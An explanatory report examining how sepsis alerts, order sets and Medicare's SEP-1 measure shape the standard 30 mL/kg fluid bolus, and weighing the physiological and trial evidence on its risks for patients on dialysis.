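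A standing order, which is an instruction approved in advance, also shortens the process from alert to treatment. It lets a nurse begin certain steps for any patient who meets set criteria, before a prescriber has seen that patient. Standing orders suit blood tests because drawing blood from someone without sepsis does little harm. A standing order for a large volume of fluid is riskier because the nurse acts on the criteria alone, and the criteria may not mention dialysis.

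Some evidence supports giving nurses a bigger role. *Promoting early identification of sepsis in hospitalized patients with nurse-led protocols* describes a Norwegian program that gave ward nurses four hours of training and a flow chart for recognizing sepsis and notifying a physician. Among patients with confirmed bloodstream infections, the odds of surviving 30 days were 2.7 times as high after the program as before (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.6). A before-and-after comparison of 881 patients cannot rule out other improvements in care over those years as the cause. The nurses did not start treatment on their own, but their training covered the importance of fluid resuscitation, so they would have learned to expect fluids as part of the response.

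### The order set

After accepting the alert, a prescriber usually opens an order set, an electronic form that groups the treatments for a condition and fills in standard doses. In Munson's Sepsis Advisor, the fluid selection defaults to 30 mL/kg, which is 2.1 liters for a 70-kilogram patient. A prescriber who wants to give less must change the order and document the clinical indication and the volume in a progress note.

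Before reaching the orders, the prescriber can review the patient's allergies, relevant laboratory results, recent antibiotics, cultures and vital signs. Munson does not list dialysis among the items on this screen. The prescriber could infer from the creatinine level that the patient is on dialysis, or could mistake that level for a sign of new kidney damage and give fluid to treat it.

A more automated version appears in HealthTrust's *Rapid Initial Assessment Optimization* (2026), a set of tip sheets for users of the record system Expanse. One sheet, dated November 2025, introduces an order called "Adult Sepsis Bolus 30 mL/kg". The form takes the patient's height and weight from the record and calculates the total in steps of 500 milliliters, up to a maximum of 5.5 liters. It then creates an order for each bag, to run one after another at 999 milliliters an hour. At that rate, two liters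 would take about two hours. A bag change is a good time to listen to the patient's lungs, but the sheet contains no instruction to do so. The prescriber can use the form to choose a smaller volume or no bolus.

Weight-based dosing gives dialysis patients more fluid when they are already retaining it, because the retained water adds to their weight. A woman carrying five extra liters weighs about five kilograms more, so the formula adds another 150 milliliters to her dose. The increase is small, but it goes in the wrong direction. For patients with obesity, the HealthTrust form uses ideal body weight, which happens to avoid the problem.

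Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Management (Emergency Dept)* (2026), an 80-page order set generated in May, gives the prescriber two options, "MEETS criteria for 30 mL/kg" and "Does NOT meet criteria for 30 mL/kg". The form lists the same orders under both: a bolus of 30 mL/kg and a continuous infusion at 126 mL an hour, with a reassessment after one liter. A physician can presumably change the dose, but it is odd to list 30 mL/kg for patients who do not meet the criteria for it.

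The form's treatment summary also calls for fluids in cases other than low blood pressure. It calls for 30 mL/kg in severe sepsis with hypotension, signs of acute organ dysfunction or a lactate above 2. Its list of organ dysfunction criteria uses the SEP-1 limits for creatinine and urine output and does not mention an exception for dialysis. Someone who overlooked the word "acute" could conclude that a dialysis patient with normal blood pressure needed the full bolus.

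Houston Methodist does build in checks. Nurses record blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate every 15 minutes during the bolus, and notify the prescriber before giving a second one. A rising breathing rate could be an early sign of fluid in the lungs. However, the written instruction to reassess the patient comes after the whole bolus has gone in. Under another standard instruction, nurses notify the provider if urine output falls below 30 milliliters an hour, but many dialysis patients always produce less than that.

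### What SEP-1 asks for

The Houston form's rate of 126 milliliters an hour is the lowest that counts under SEP-1, the Medicare measure of sepsis care. The measure's rules explain much of what looks arbitrary in American sepsis order sets.

SEP-1 covers adult inpatients with a diagnosis code for sepsis, severe sepsis or septic shock. Reviewers check whether staff measured lactate, drew blood cultures, gave broad-spectrum antibiotics and completed the other steps on time. Hospitals assign these codes at the end of the stay, so emergency department staff can't be sure which cases will count. A hospital that wants a good score therefore has a reason to treat every plausible case as if it will count. The measure excludes patients who get two liters of fluid because of a false alert and go home with a different diagnosis.

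The fluid step applies when the patient has septic shock or initial hypotension, meaning low blood pressure around the time severe sepsis appears. Under SEP-1, a lactate of 4 or more is enough for septic shock, even if blood pressure is normal. The target is 30 mL/kg, and an order up to 10 percent below that is acceptable without explanation.

Quality Reporting Center, the Medicare contractor, explained in August 2024 that to meet the three-hour limit, a prescriber must order the fluid and staff must start it between six hours before the triggering event and three hours after it. If the patient has both triggers, the window is measured from the earlier one. The chart must show that the patient received the full volume, but Quality Reporting Center told hospitals that the infusion can finish after the window ends. Only fluid running faster than 125 milliliters an hour counts. At 126 milliliters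 an hour, 2.1 liters would take almost 17 hours and could still meet the requirement, whereas the clinical guidelines suggest giving that volume within three hours.

A slower infusion gives staff more time to notice trouble and stop, but it does not help a dialysis patient get rid of the fluid. However, if a nurse halts a two-liter infusion after 800 milliliters because the patient is struggling to breathe, the patient has not received the ordered volume, and the case appears to fail unless a prescriber has changed the order and recorded why.

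A prescriber must also have ordered the fluid and specified its type, volume, and either a rate or a duration, unless the patient received it before reaching the hospital. A charge nurse's spoken instruction, like the one in Henderson, would not have counted by itself.

Scoring has been all-or-nothing since Medicare introduced the measure in 2015, according to Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023). If staff draw the cultures, give the right antibiotic within the hour and repeat the lactate, but miss the fluid requirement, the hospital gets no credit for that patient.

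### How much money depends on it

For its first years, SEP-1 was a pay-for-reporting measure, meaning that a hospital had to submit its results but a poor result did not reduce its payments. Reporting still affects payments. *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the July rule by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, states that hospitals that fail the reporting requirements lose a quarter of their annual payment update.

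The SEP-1 score itself now also affects a hospital's Medicare payments. Quality Reporting Center (2024) announced that SEP-1 would enter the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program with results from 2024, which affected payments from fiscal year 2026. Under this program, Medicare withholds 2 percent of each participating hospital's base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. CMS listed no change to SEP-1 in its summary of the July rule.

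Medicare payments to hospitals for the year that began on October 1, 2026, depend partly on their 2025 scores. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) places SEP-1 in the safety domain, which makes up a quarter of the total score. Hospitals need a pass rate of 61.8 percent to start earning achievement points and 86.1 percent to earn full points. Medicare sets the lower threshold at the median from an earlier period, here 2023, so a typical hospital was failing nearly four in ten cases that year.

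SEP-1 affects only a small part of a hospital's Medicare payment. It is one of six measures in the safety domain and, if all six have the same weight, determines about 4 percent of the hospital's score. For a hospital with $100 million in base payments, Medicare withholds $2 million, of which SEP-1 accounts for roughly $83,000. The actual gain or loss depends on how other hospitals perform. Few physicians would know this figure, and fewer would give a patient two liters of fluid because of it. They are more likely to feel pressure from the hospital's internal reports, its public scores and the messages they get when a case fails the measure.

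### The lesser-volume clause

Before 2022, physicians had few ways to give a patient with kidney failure less than the full volume of fluid without failing the measure. ICD10monitor's *Important Update* describes one, which was for the patient, or someone authorized to speak for her, to refuse the fluid. A doctor worried about a weak heart or failing kidneys could explain the risk, mention that she was free to decline, and write down her answer. If she declined, her refusal appeared in the chart as the reason for the smaller volume, even though the doctor's medical judgment had prompted it.

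From January 1, 2022, Medicare accepted a smaller volume if the clinician documented a reason for it. As Quality Reporting Center set out the conditions in 2024, a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant has to:

- order the smaller amount, either as a fixed volume such as 500 mL or by weight, such as 10 mL/kg
- record that amount and the reason for it together in one place, such as a note or the order itself

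The non-exhaustive list of accepted reasons for giving less than the standard volume includes renal failure, heart failure, concern about fluid overload and a blood pressure that has already responded to a smaller volume. In one of the contractor's worked examples, a patient weighs 100 kilograms, so the standard volume would be three liters. The emergency physician writes "Giving 500 mL due to CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and orders that amount over an hour, which makes 500 milliliters the new target.

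These details come from version 5.16 of the measure's manual, which required the same clinician to order the fluid and document the reason. A questioner from a teaching hospital complained that cases often failed when residents and attending physicians shared care or handed patients off, even though one of the doctors had written the exception. Quality Reporting Center replied that version 5.17, for patients discharged in 2025, would let one clinician order the fluid and another document the reason. Version 5.18 governs all of 2026, as Quality Reporting Center's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025) announced. Hospitals will need to check the wording again, because Quality Reporting Center's *Updated Specifications Manual* (2026) introduces a version with revised SEP-1 guidance for discharges from January 2027.

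There is no minimum volume of fluid and no deadline for recording the reason, so a physician can treat the patient first and complete the note later in the stay. Giving no fluid is much harder to justify. A participant asked whether "no fluids due to volume overload" would be acceptable for a patient with low blood pressure, and the contractor said it would not. A chart with no fluid passes only if it records an implanted heart pump, a refusal by the patient or her representative, or a statement that she would not respond to fluid, based on a measurement of how much blood her heart pumps.

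The table shows how these rules apply to a 70-kilogram dialysis patient who has sepsis with low blood pressure, assuming that staff start any fluid on time, run it fast enough and finish it.

| What the chart shows | Fluid requirement |
|---|---|
| 2,100 mL ordered, no comment | Met |
| 500 mL ordered; physician writes "500 mL due to renal failure" | Met |
| 500 mL ordered; only the nurse records the reason | Not met |
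| 100 mL given with an antibiotic; physician writes "100 mL due to fluid overload" | Met |
| No fluid; physician writes "no fluids due to volume overload" | Not met |
| No fluid; physician notes that cardiac output shows she will not respond | Accepted |

The fourth and fifth patients receive nearly the same treatment, since 100 milliliters is less than half a cup, but only one of the cases passes. A physician who knows the rules can satisfy the measure while giving a dialysis patient almost no fluid, but a case fails if the physician writes a sensible sentence in the wrong form.

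A nurse's objection does not satisfy the lesser-volume clause, even if it is well founded and carefully charted. Nurses may document a patient's refusal or a measurement showing that the patient will not respond to fluid, but they cannot set a smaller target. If the woman in Henderson had been a SEP-1 case under these rules, Hart's warning would have helped the hospital's score only if it led a prescriber to order a smaller volume and document the reason. A physician who ordered dopamine and no fluid, which may be what happened, would have failed the requirement unless one of the three exceptions applied.

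### Does the measure force harmful fluids?

Medicare's rules do not force hospitals to give dialysis patients two liters of fluid. A physician can specify a smaller volume and cite renal failure as the reason, and the case still passes. Most hospitals fail many cases, and a failed case has little direct financial effect, so clinicians do not have to endanger a patient's lungs to protect the hospital's Medicare payments.

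Ordering a smaller bolus takes more work than ordering the full one, which is already on the form and needs no explanation. The physician, who may have several other sick patients at the time, has to know that the exception exists, that the volume and the reason must be recorded together, and that an order for "no fluids" doesn't qualify. A later note can also cancel the exception and make the full volume the target again. This happens in another of the contractor's examples, where a physician orders 250 milliliters for mild hypotension and the chart has a note from three and a half hours later about giving 30 mL/kg for septic shock.

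The measure also checks for too little fluid but not for too much. Two liters given without comment to a patient who makes no urine meets the fluid requirement, even if she needs a ventilator that night. SEP-1 requires staff to reassess the patient's volume status and circulation if her blood pressure stays low after the fluid or her first lactate was 4 or higher. That reassessment could reveal fluid overload, but it comes after the infusion.

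Hospitals can add pressure of their own. Medicare doesn't require an order form to default to 30 mL/kg or to an infusion rate of a liter an hour, and its rules would allow a blank field that the physician has to fill in. Munson requires a progress note, although the 2024 guidance also accepted a comment in the order. The committee that designed the form may be responsible for some of the harm that people attribute to SEP-1.

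The evidence behind the measure is weaker. SCCM notes that the 2026 guidelines keep the conditional recommendation of at least 30 mL/kg and add remarks on individualized dosing. A conditional recommendation means that the best choice may differ from patient to patient. According to the guidelines, such recommendations are less suitable as performance measures than strong ones. SEP-1 nevertheless makes this one a pass-or-fail requirement. It allows for individual judgment through the lesser-volume clause, which works for a physician who knows about the clause and has time to use it.

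A higher score may not mean fewer deaths either. Becker's, a trade publication, reported on a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* that found no association between SEP-1 compliance and lower mortality after accounting for how complicated the patients were. Patients whose care did not comply tended to be older and have more chronic illness, and more often arrived without a fever. Many dialysis patients fit that description. This suggests that hospitals with many dialysis patients may get lower scores because of whom they treat, though an observational study cannot show that the fluid requirement harms patients or fails to help them. Healio reported in 2023 that experts from the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other groups had raised concerns about linking the measure to payment.

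### What alerts do to treatment and survival

If alerts set off this whole chain, patients in hospitals that use them should get more fluid. Two randomized trials tested this, with opposite results.

Downing (2019) reported the earlier trial in *Electronic health record-based clinical decision support alert for severe sepsis*. It ran on general wards and step-down units at Stanford from December 2014 to July 2016. The hospital's software randomly sent or withheld an alert for each patient who met its criteria for severe sepsis. Within three hours, 35 percent of patients in the alert group had new antibiotic orders, compared with 37 percent of the others. The alert made no significant difference to deaths, transfers to intensive care or the share of patients who received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid.

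An alert that changes so little is unlikely to have caused much fluid overload, since an alert alone does not lead to an infusion. But the trial is more than a decade old, and physicians then may have been less used to such alerts or may already have known which of their patients were sick.

SCREEN, a trial in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021, had a very different result. At first, the alert ran silently in every ward. Every two months, its messages became visible in five more wards, chosen at random, until all of them had it. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, the analysis included 60,055 patients. Within 12 hours of an alert, patients on wards where the messages were visible were 2.17 times as likely to have intravenous fluid ordered as patients whose alerts stayed hidden, and 1.30 times as likely to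 have a lactate test. Their adjusted risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower than that of patients without screening.

This is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, and it makes it hard to argue against alerts outright. One weakness of the design is that wards only moved from hidden to visible alerts, so the patients whose alerts were visible were mostly treated in the later months, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. The researchers adjusted for changes over time, but the adjustment probably didn't remove all of the pandemic's effect. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the fluids from the effects of everything else that followed an alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* suggests that better communication between nurses and the medical team may have contributed.

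Neither trial provides direct evidence about dialysis patients, because neither reported separate results for them or included fluid overload among its main reported outcomes. In SCREEN, an order for fluid could mean a quarter of a liter or three liters.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports that kidney replacement therapy, the general term for dialysis and similar treatments, was used more on the SCREEN wards with visible alerts. The article suggests that changes in antibiotic treatment may have contributed, since some antibiotics can damage the kidneys. Extra fluid is another possible cause, because doctors also start dialysis to remove excess fluid, and fluid orders had more than doubled. Some patients may also have lived long enough to need dialysis. The published results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a count of patients treated for fluid overload would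 have helped.

The SCREEN alert also differed from many American ones in using qSOFA, a short version of SOFA that includes only breathing rate, systolic blood pressure and mental state. A dialysis patient's usual creatinine could not trigger it. A hospital whose alert can be triggered that way therefore cannot assume that the drop in mortality seen with SCREEN would extend to its own dialysis patients.

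## What a large fluid bolus does to a dialysis patient

A 2.1-liter intravenous bolus is meant to stay in the bloodstream, but most of it leaks into the tissues, and a patient without working kidneys has no quick way to get rid of it. This is good reason to fear the standard bolus in dialysis patients. Yet most studies have not found that those who receive the full volume do worse than those who receive less, and some evidence suggests that withholding it can be dangerous.

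### Where the fluid goes

The fluid is normally a crystalloid, which is water with dissolved salts. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* (Eraky, Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how crystalloids cross the walls of the blood vessels into the spaces between the body's cells. By a common textbook estimate, only about a quarter of the volume stays in the bloodstream once the fluid has spread out. Of 2,100 milliliters, that leaves about 525 in the vessels and almost 1,600 in the tissues. The share in the vessels is higher during the infusion, so blood pressure can rise during a bolus and fall again soon afterwards.

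Most of the leakage happens in the capillaries, the smallest vessels. The Starling equation describes it:

J = K × [(Pc − Pi) − σ × (πc − πi)]

J is the flow out of the capillary. Pc and Pi are the fluid pressures inside and outside it, and πc and πi measure how strongly the proteins on each side attract water. K describes how easily water crosses the capillary wall, and σ, which ranges from 0 to 1, describes how well the wall holds proteins back. In sepsis, inflammation widens the gaps between the cells that line the capillary, so K rises and σ falls. A bolus then raises Pc and dilutes the proteins in the blood, which lowers πc. These changes all increase the flow out of the vessels, so probably even less than a quarter of the bolus stays in a septic patient's bloodstream.

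In sepsis, blood vessels widen because the body produces nitric oxide and other substances that relax the muscle in their walls. The veins hold most of the blood, and when they stretch, less of it flows back to the heart and blood pressure falls, even if the patient has lost no fluid.

Sepsis widens a dialysis patient's veins as it does anyone else's. Eraky and colleagues argue that this makes room for extra fluid even in people with kidney or heart failure, and that swollen legs show excess fluid in the tissues rather than in the blood. Murali similarly warns in *Fluid Administration in End-Stage Renal Disease for Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* that these patients may look overloaded when they have too little fluid in their vessels. Swollen legs alone are therefore a poor reason to refuse a septic patient fluid.

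In a person with working kidneys, surplus fluid in the tissues drains back into the blood and leaves as urine, though after septic shock this often takes several days. In the first few hours, a septic patient whose kidneys were healthy may also pass little urine. A dialysis patient differs mainly because she may arrive with surplus fluid that has built up since her last session and cannot pass the new fluid once she starts to recover.

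She also retains the salt in the fluid until dialysis removes it. Normal saline, the simplest crystalloid, contains 154 millimoles of sodium per liter, so 2,100 milliliters contain about 7.4 grams of sodium, or 19 grams of table salt. Dialysis patients are usually advised to stay below 2.3 grams of sodium a day, so this is roughly three days' allowance. The salt holds water in her body and makes her thirsty.

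A large fluid bolus endangers the lungs because the left side of the heart has to pass on all the blood that the right side pumps into them. After years of high blood pressure, many dialysis patients have a thick, stiff left ventricle that fills only at a higher pressure. The added fluid raises that pressure further, which backs up into the lung capillaries and forces fluid out of them. Lymph vessels drain this fluid at first. When they can no longer keep up, it collects in the lung tissue and then in the air sacs, and the patient breathes faster as her oxygen level falls. Sepsis makes the capillaries leak, so this can happen at a lower pressure than in a patient without sepsis.

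Sepsis can also cause fluid to build up in the lungs of a patient who has been given very little. *Sepsis in end-stage renal disease patients*, a study of septic patients in intensive care, found that those with permanent kidney failure were more likely than others to need a ventilator and vasopressors, and more likely to die. If one of them needs a ventilator after a bolus, the chart may not show whether the cause was the fluid, the infection or a missed dialysis session.

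### Getting 2.1 liters back out

Dialysis can remove the fluid, but only at a limited rate. Yaxley and colleagues put the maximum at about one liter an hour for intermittent hemodialysis, the usual kind, and about 150 milliliters an hour for continuous dialysis, a slower treatment that runs around the clock in intensive care.

For a 70-kilogram patient, the standard bolus runs in at 700 milliliters an hour. Intermittent dialysis at its maximum rate would take a little over two hours to remove the full bolus, and continuous dialysis would take 14 hours. If continuous dialysis ran throughout the infusion, it would remove at most 450 milliliters, and the patient would still gain at least 1,650 milliliters.

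A patient who arrives just before a scheduled session already carries excess fluid. If she has gained 2.5 liters since her last session, the bolus brings the surplus to 4.6 liters, which is more than a standard four-hour session can remove.

Low blood pressure slows fluid removal, so the fluid is hardest to remove from a patient who received it because her pressure was low. A person of this size has about three liters of plasma, the liquid part of blood, and at a liter an hour the machine removes a third of that volume every hour. Water from the tissues has to replace it to keep the pressure up, and leaky capillaries make it less likely that this will happen in time. If it doesn't, staff have to slow the removal or stop it.

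Continuous dialysis is gentler than intermittent dialysis, and Yaxley and colleagues prefer it for unstable patients. They report that in some trials about 10 percent of participants assigned to intermittent dialysis had to switch because their circulation could not tolerate it. Intermittent dialysis is still the usual method in American intensive care units. A patient with a fistula also needs a temporary catheter for continuous treatment, because needles that stay in a fistula for days can damage it. In one study of patients who had continuous dialysis through a fistula or graft, 6 percent lost the access permanently and another 10 percent needed a catheter.

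Staff can also use the machine to remove water without cleaning the blood at the same time, which disturbs blood pressure less, or give a vasopressor during the session to support blood pressure. Peritoneal dialysis removes water slowly, so it is a poor choice for someone already struggling to breathe.

Because of these limits, the risk of a bolus depends partly on how quickly the hospital can start dialysis. Two liters are riskier at midnight in a hospital that has to call a dialysis nurse in from home than at noon in a unit with one down the hall. Yaxley and colleagues advise that extra dialysis may be necessary when a patient receives large volumes, and it makes sense to arrange it before the second liter rather than after the patient becomes breathless.

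### Do dialysis patients who get the full volume do worse?

Many physicians already give dialysis patients less than the full bolus. Murali cites three studies in which patients with permanent kidney failure were less likely than others to receive the full 30 mL/kg. Researchers can therefore compare patients who received the full volume with those who received less, although physicians chose the volume rather than assigning it at random.

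Rajdev, Leifer and colleagues (2020) compared septic patients on hemodialysis with septic patients without kidney failure, and recorded who received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid within six hours. Eraky and colleagues summarize a case-control study of this kind. Among patients who received the full volume, those with kidney failure did not have significantly higher rates of intubation, death or urgent dialysis than the others, and did not have longer stays. Among patients with kidney failure, deaths, length of stay and urgent dialysis did not differ significantly between those who received the full volume and those who received less. Eraky and colleagues report that other observational studies had similar results.

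ProCESS, a trial of 1,341 people with septic shock, had similar results. It randomized patients to different treatment protocols rather than different fluid volumes, and researchers later analyzed those with permanent kidney failure separately. Most of them had received more than 30 mL/kg in the first six hours, though their average was lower than that of the other participants. Their outcomes were similar to the other participants', and those who received larger volumes did no worse.

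Another result from the same analysis is a reason to interpret it cautiously. Among participants without kidney failure, those who received at least 30 mL/kg had 1.64 times the odds of dying within 90 days (confidence interval 1.03 to 2.61). Physicians probably gave more fluid to sicker patients, who were more likely to die whatever they received. If both results instead reflected the effects of fluid, it would be dangerous for people who can excrete it and harmless for people who can't, which is less plausible.

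*Relationship Between Fluid Administration During the First Three Hours of Sepsis Resuscitation*, a study of 172 patients in 17 Japanese intensive care units, shows how much differences in illness severity can distort a comparison of fluid volumes. Of the patients who received 30 mL/kg within three hours, 29.7 percent died within 28 days, compared with 12.2 percent of those who received less. The first group was sicker from the start, with a median SOFA score of 9 rather than 7. When the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, the difference in mortality was no longer significant.

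In dialysis patients, the distortion could make a large bolus look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A physician may give the full bolus to the patient who looks driest, perhaps because she has just come from a session, and a smaller one to the patient with crackles in her lungs. The full bolus will then look safe because the patients most likely to be harmed by it never received it. Another physician may give the most fluid to whoever has the lowest blood pressure, which makes the bolus look deadly. Small studies are also hard to interpret, because a finding of "no significant difference" among a few dozen patients is compatible with substantial harm or substantial benefit.

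### The evidence that withholding fluid does harm

The main evidence against giving less fluid comes from a retrospective analysis of adults who came to an emergency department with sepsis or septic shock. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) cite it in the guidelines *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* in their rationale for the standard bolus. Patients who did not receive 30 mL/kg within three hours had higher odds of dying in the hospital, took longer to recover from low blood pressure and stayed longer in intensive care. These associations also held among patients with permanent kidney failure and those with heart failure. The analysis is probably a 2019 study by Kuttab and colleagues, which Eraky and colleagues describe in similar terms.

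This finding deserves weight because it contradicts the intuition that led physicians to give less fluid. But patients who received less may have done worse for other reasons. If staff recognize sepsis late, the patient receives fluid and antibiotics late. A patient who dies two hours after arrival has not had time to receive the full amount, so her death counts against the smaller volume. Some patients receive less because they are frail or have asked for limited treatment. Statistical adjustment can account for some of these differences, but only if they were recorded.

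An older trial also suggests that vigorous early treatment helps. *Early goal-directed therapy in patients with end-stage renal disease* (2004) reanalyzed a randomized trial that compared conventional care with a protocol of fluids, vasopressors and other treatments adjusted to repeated measurements. Yaxley and colleagues report that the few dialysis patients in that trial seemed to benefit more than the other participants. However, the protocol changed several treatments at once, so the result cannot be credited to the fluid.

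Meta-analyses have not settled the question. Eraky and colleagues cite two that found no increase in deaths, length of stay or ventilator use with the full volume in patients at risk of overload, and a third that suggested possible harm in kidney failure. They also cite a study in which patients treated according to the guideline were less likely to go home from the hospital. Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise, but if physicians in most of the original studies chose the volume based on the patient's condition, the pooled estimate has the same flaw as those studies.

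Low blood pressure can itself harm a dialysis patient. Yaxley and colleagues note that prolonged low pressure raises the risk of a clot in the fistula. A physician who withholds fluid and doesn't raise the pressure some other way may protect the patient's lungs but leave her without a working fistula for dialysis.

### Heart failure

Heart failure raises the same worry, since a weak or stiff heart can't handle a sudden increase in volume. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient* reviews the research, focusing on hearts that pump normally but fill poorly, as many dialysis patients' hearts do. Three of the studies it covers found that septic patients with heart failure received significantly less fluid than others. A fourth found that heart failure and kidney failure each delayed the start of fluids. The 15 studies of these patients' outcomes had mixed results.

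*Fluid resuscitation and outcomes in heart failure patients with severe sepsis* (Acharya, Patel and colleagues, 2021) covers 671 adults, with and without heart failure, who came to one hospital's emergency department between 2017 and 2019. It mainly measured how often each group received at least 30 mL/kg of fluid within six hours. Eraky and colleagues summarize a case-control study in which heart failure patients who received that amount were no more likely to need intensive care or a ventilator than those who received less.

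These studies have the same weakness as the dialysis studies, because physicians could reserve the full bolus for the patients who seemed able to take it. The comparison between the two conditions is also limited because a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more water, can help a heart failure patient with working kidneys but does nothing for a dialysis patient who produces no urine.

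### What CLOVERS found

CLOVERS is the largest randomized trial on this question. It ran at 60 American centers from 2018 to 2022 and enrolled 1,563 adults with suspected infection whose systolic pressure was still below 100 after at least a liter of fluid. For the next 24 hours, half were treated restrictively, with vasopressors first and extra fluid only as a rescue. The liberal group received further boluses first and vasopressors later. Deaths were similar in the two groups, and the trial stopped early because it was unlikely to find a difference.

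Researchers later analyzed the 196 participants with advanced kidney disease separately, 89 of whom were on long-term dialysis. The table shows how many participants in each group died before going home, up to day 90. A hazard ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with the restrictive treatment.

| Kidney function | Deaths, restrictive | Deaths, liberal | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
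|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term dialysis | 9 of 44 (20%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.81) |
| Advanced kidney disease without dialysis | 11 of 48 (23%) | 20 of 59 (34%) | 0.64 (0.31 to 1.33) |
| No advanced kidney disease | 89 of 690 (13%) | 75 of 677 (11%) | 1.18 (0.87 to 1.60) |

This is stronger evidence than any of the retrospective comparisons because patients were randomly assigned to treatment. The benefit was also clearest in the patients least able to excrete fluid, which fits the physiology. Across all 196 participants with advanced kidney disease, those in the restrictive group also averaged 4.5 more days alive and off a ventilator during the first 28 days.

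Still, the dialysis result depends on 30 deaths. The researchers planned this analysis after the trial, did not adjust for multiple comparisons, and described the findings as hypothesis-generating. A drop in mortality from 47 to 20 percent would be an extraordinary effect for one day's difference in fluids. Effects of that size in small subgroups usually shrink in repeat studies.

CLOVERS also tested only the fluid given after the first bolus. Participants with advanced kidney disease had already received an average of about 1.85 liters when they entered the trial. Over the next six hours, the median was another 424 milliliters in the restrictive group and 2,300 in the liberal group. The totals were roughly 2.3 and 4.2 liters, or about 32 and 59 mL/kg for a 70 kg patient, so even the restrictive group received about as much as the standard bolus. The trial is evidence against continuing to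 give large amounts of fluid after the first two liters, but it does not show that dialysis patients do better with half a liter than with two.

Eraky and colleagues report the trial's fluid volumes of 424 and 2,300 milliliters but leave out the fluid patients had already received. They conclude that restricting fluid and starting vasopressors early benefits septic patients on dialysis. A University of Maryland teaching note, labeled as the writer's opinion, says the evidence is probably now sufficient to favor vasopressors over fluid in advanced kidney disease. These conclusions seem reasonable for patients who have already had two liters, but the trial did not test them in patients who have just arrived.

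CLOVERS also excluded anyone with signs of fluid overload, such as crackles in both lungs or fluid on a chest X-ray, so it did not include the dialysis patients clinicians worry about most.

Yaxley and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no prospective study had specifically examined fluid resuscitation in long-term dialysis patients. CLOVERS included such patients but was not designed to study them. In their discussions of initial fluid, neither the March 2026 review by Eraky and colleagues nor the 2026 guidelines cite a trial designed to study fluid resuscitation in these patients.

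### "At least" and "up to"

Of the two main guidelines, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's suggests at least 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's suggests up to 30 mL/kg in the initial phase, according to a summary by HealthManagement.org, *ESICM 2025 Guideline on Fluid Therapy in Adult Critically Ill Patients*. For a 70-kilogram patient, 2.1 liters is therefore the suggested minimum under the first guideline and the suggested maximum under the second. Both allow clinicians to give more or less.

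The two panels relied on nearly the same evidence but disagree about which mistake to guard against. The European panel found no trial that had compared 30 mL/kg with another volume, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. One panel rates the certainty of the evidence as low and the other as very low.

Prescott and colleagues argue that most patients with low blood pressure from sepsis benefit from 30 mL/kg or more, and that harm generally comes with volumes above about 50 mL/kg. They cite an observational study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received a moderate volume (median 4 liters) died less often than those who received around 1.6 or 6.1 liters. The European panel puts more weight on differences between patients, advising clinicians to adjust the volume for heart disease, the source of the infection and fluid loss, and to check whether the patient is likely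 to respond before giving more.

The 50 mL/kg threshold is hard to apply to someone on dialysis. If a 70-kilogram patient arrives with three liters of fluid above her usual post-dialysis weight and receives the standard 30 mL/kg bolus (2.1 liters), she has a surplus of 5.1 liters, or 73 mL/kg. The comparison with the threshold is rough because she gained part of that surplus over days rather than hours. But the bolus formula does not account for the excess fluid a patient already has, which in a dialysis patient can exceed the bolus itself.

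Neither guideline gives a separate dose for dialysis patients. *Impact of Fluid Resuscitation in End-Stage Renal Disease Patients With Septic Shock* noted the same omission in the 2016 edition of the Surviving Sepsis guidelines. The campaign's 2026 rationale for the bolus mentions kidney failure only when discussing the study that found harm from too little fluid. Its remark about individual patients allows a physician to order less fluid but gives no guidance on how much less.

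Guidelines for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in people with diabetes, are more specific. Treatment normally requires several liters of fluid, but Eraky and colleagues report that the American Diabetes Association's 2024 guidelines recommend boluses of only 250 milliliters for patients with kidney or heart failure, with frequent reassessment. The reasoning only partly applies to sepsis. High blood sugar dehydrates people with ketoacidosis by making them urinate, which patients without kidney function cannot do, whereas sepsis widens these patients' blood vessels just as it does in other patients. Still, the example shows that a guideline committee can recommend a dose for kidney failure without waiting for a large trial.

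The European wording seems to suit dialysis patients better. It lets a physician start with 500 milliliters and give more if the patient needs it, without treating the smaller first dose as a departure from the standard.

### Ways to treat low blood pressure with less fluid

Eraky and colleagues recommend small boluses for patients with kidney or heart failure, with an examination after each one. For a 70-kilogram patient, a 250-milliliter bolus is about 3.6 mL/kg, so eight of them come to almost the full standard volume. The patient may still receive all eight, but after each of the first seven the staff can decide whether to stop by checking whether her blood pressure has risen, whether she is breathing faster and whether she has new crackles in her lungs.

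Dynamic tests measure how the heart responds to more volume, and SCCM suggests them over physical examination or a single static measurement. In a passive leg raise, staff tilt the bed so that the patient's legs are higher than her chest. This sends blood from her legs to her heart, with much the same effect as a small bolus. If her heart then pumps noticeably more with each beat, she is likely to respond to fluid. If it doesn't, more fluid will probably raise the pressure in her lungs without improving her circulation. The test suits a dialysis patient because staff can undo it by lowering her legs.

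The case for routine testing is not strong, however. The European panel considered eight trials that compared it with usual care and found no significant difference in deaths, time off a ventilator or need for dialysis. Even a positive test shows only that the heart can pump more, not that the patient needs the fluid or that her lungs can tolerate it.

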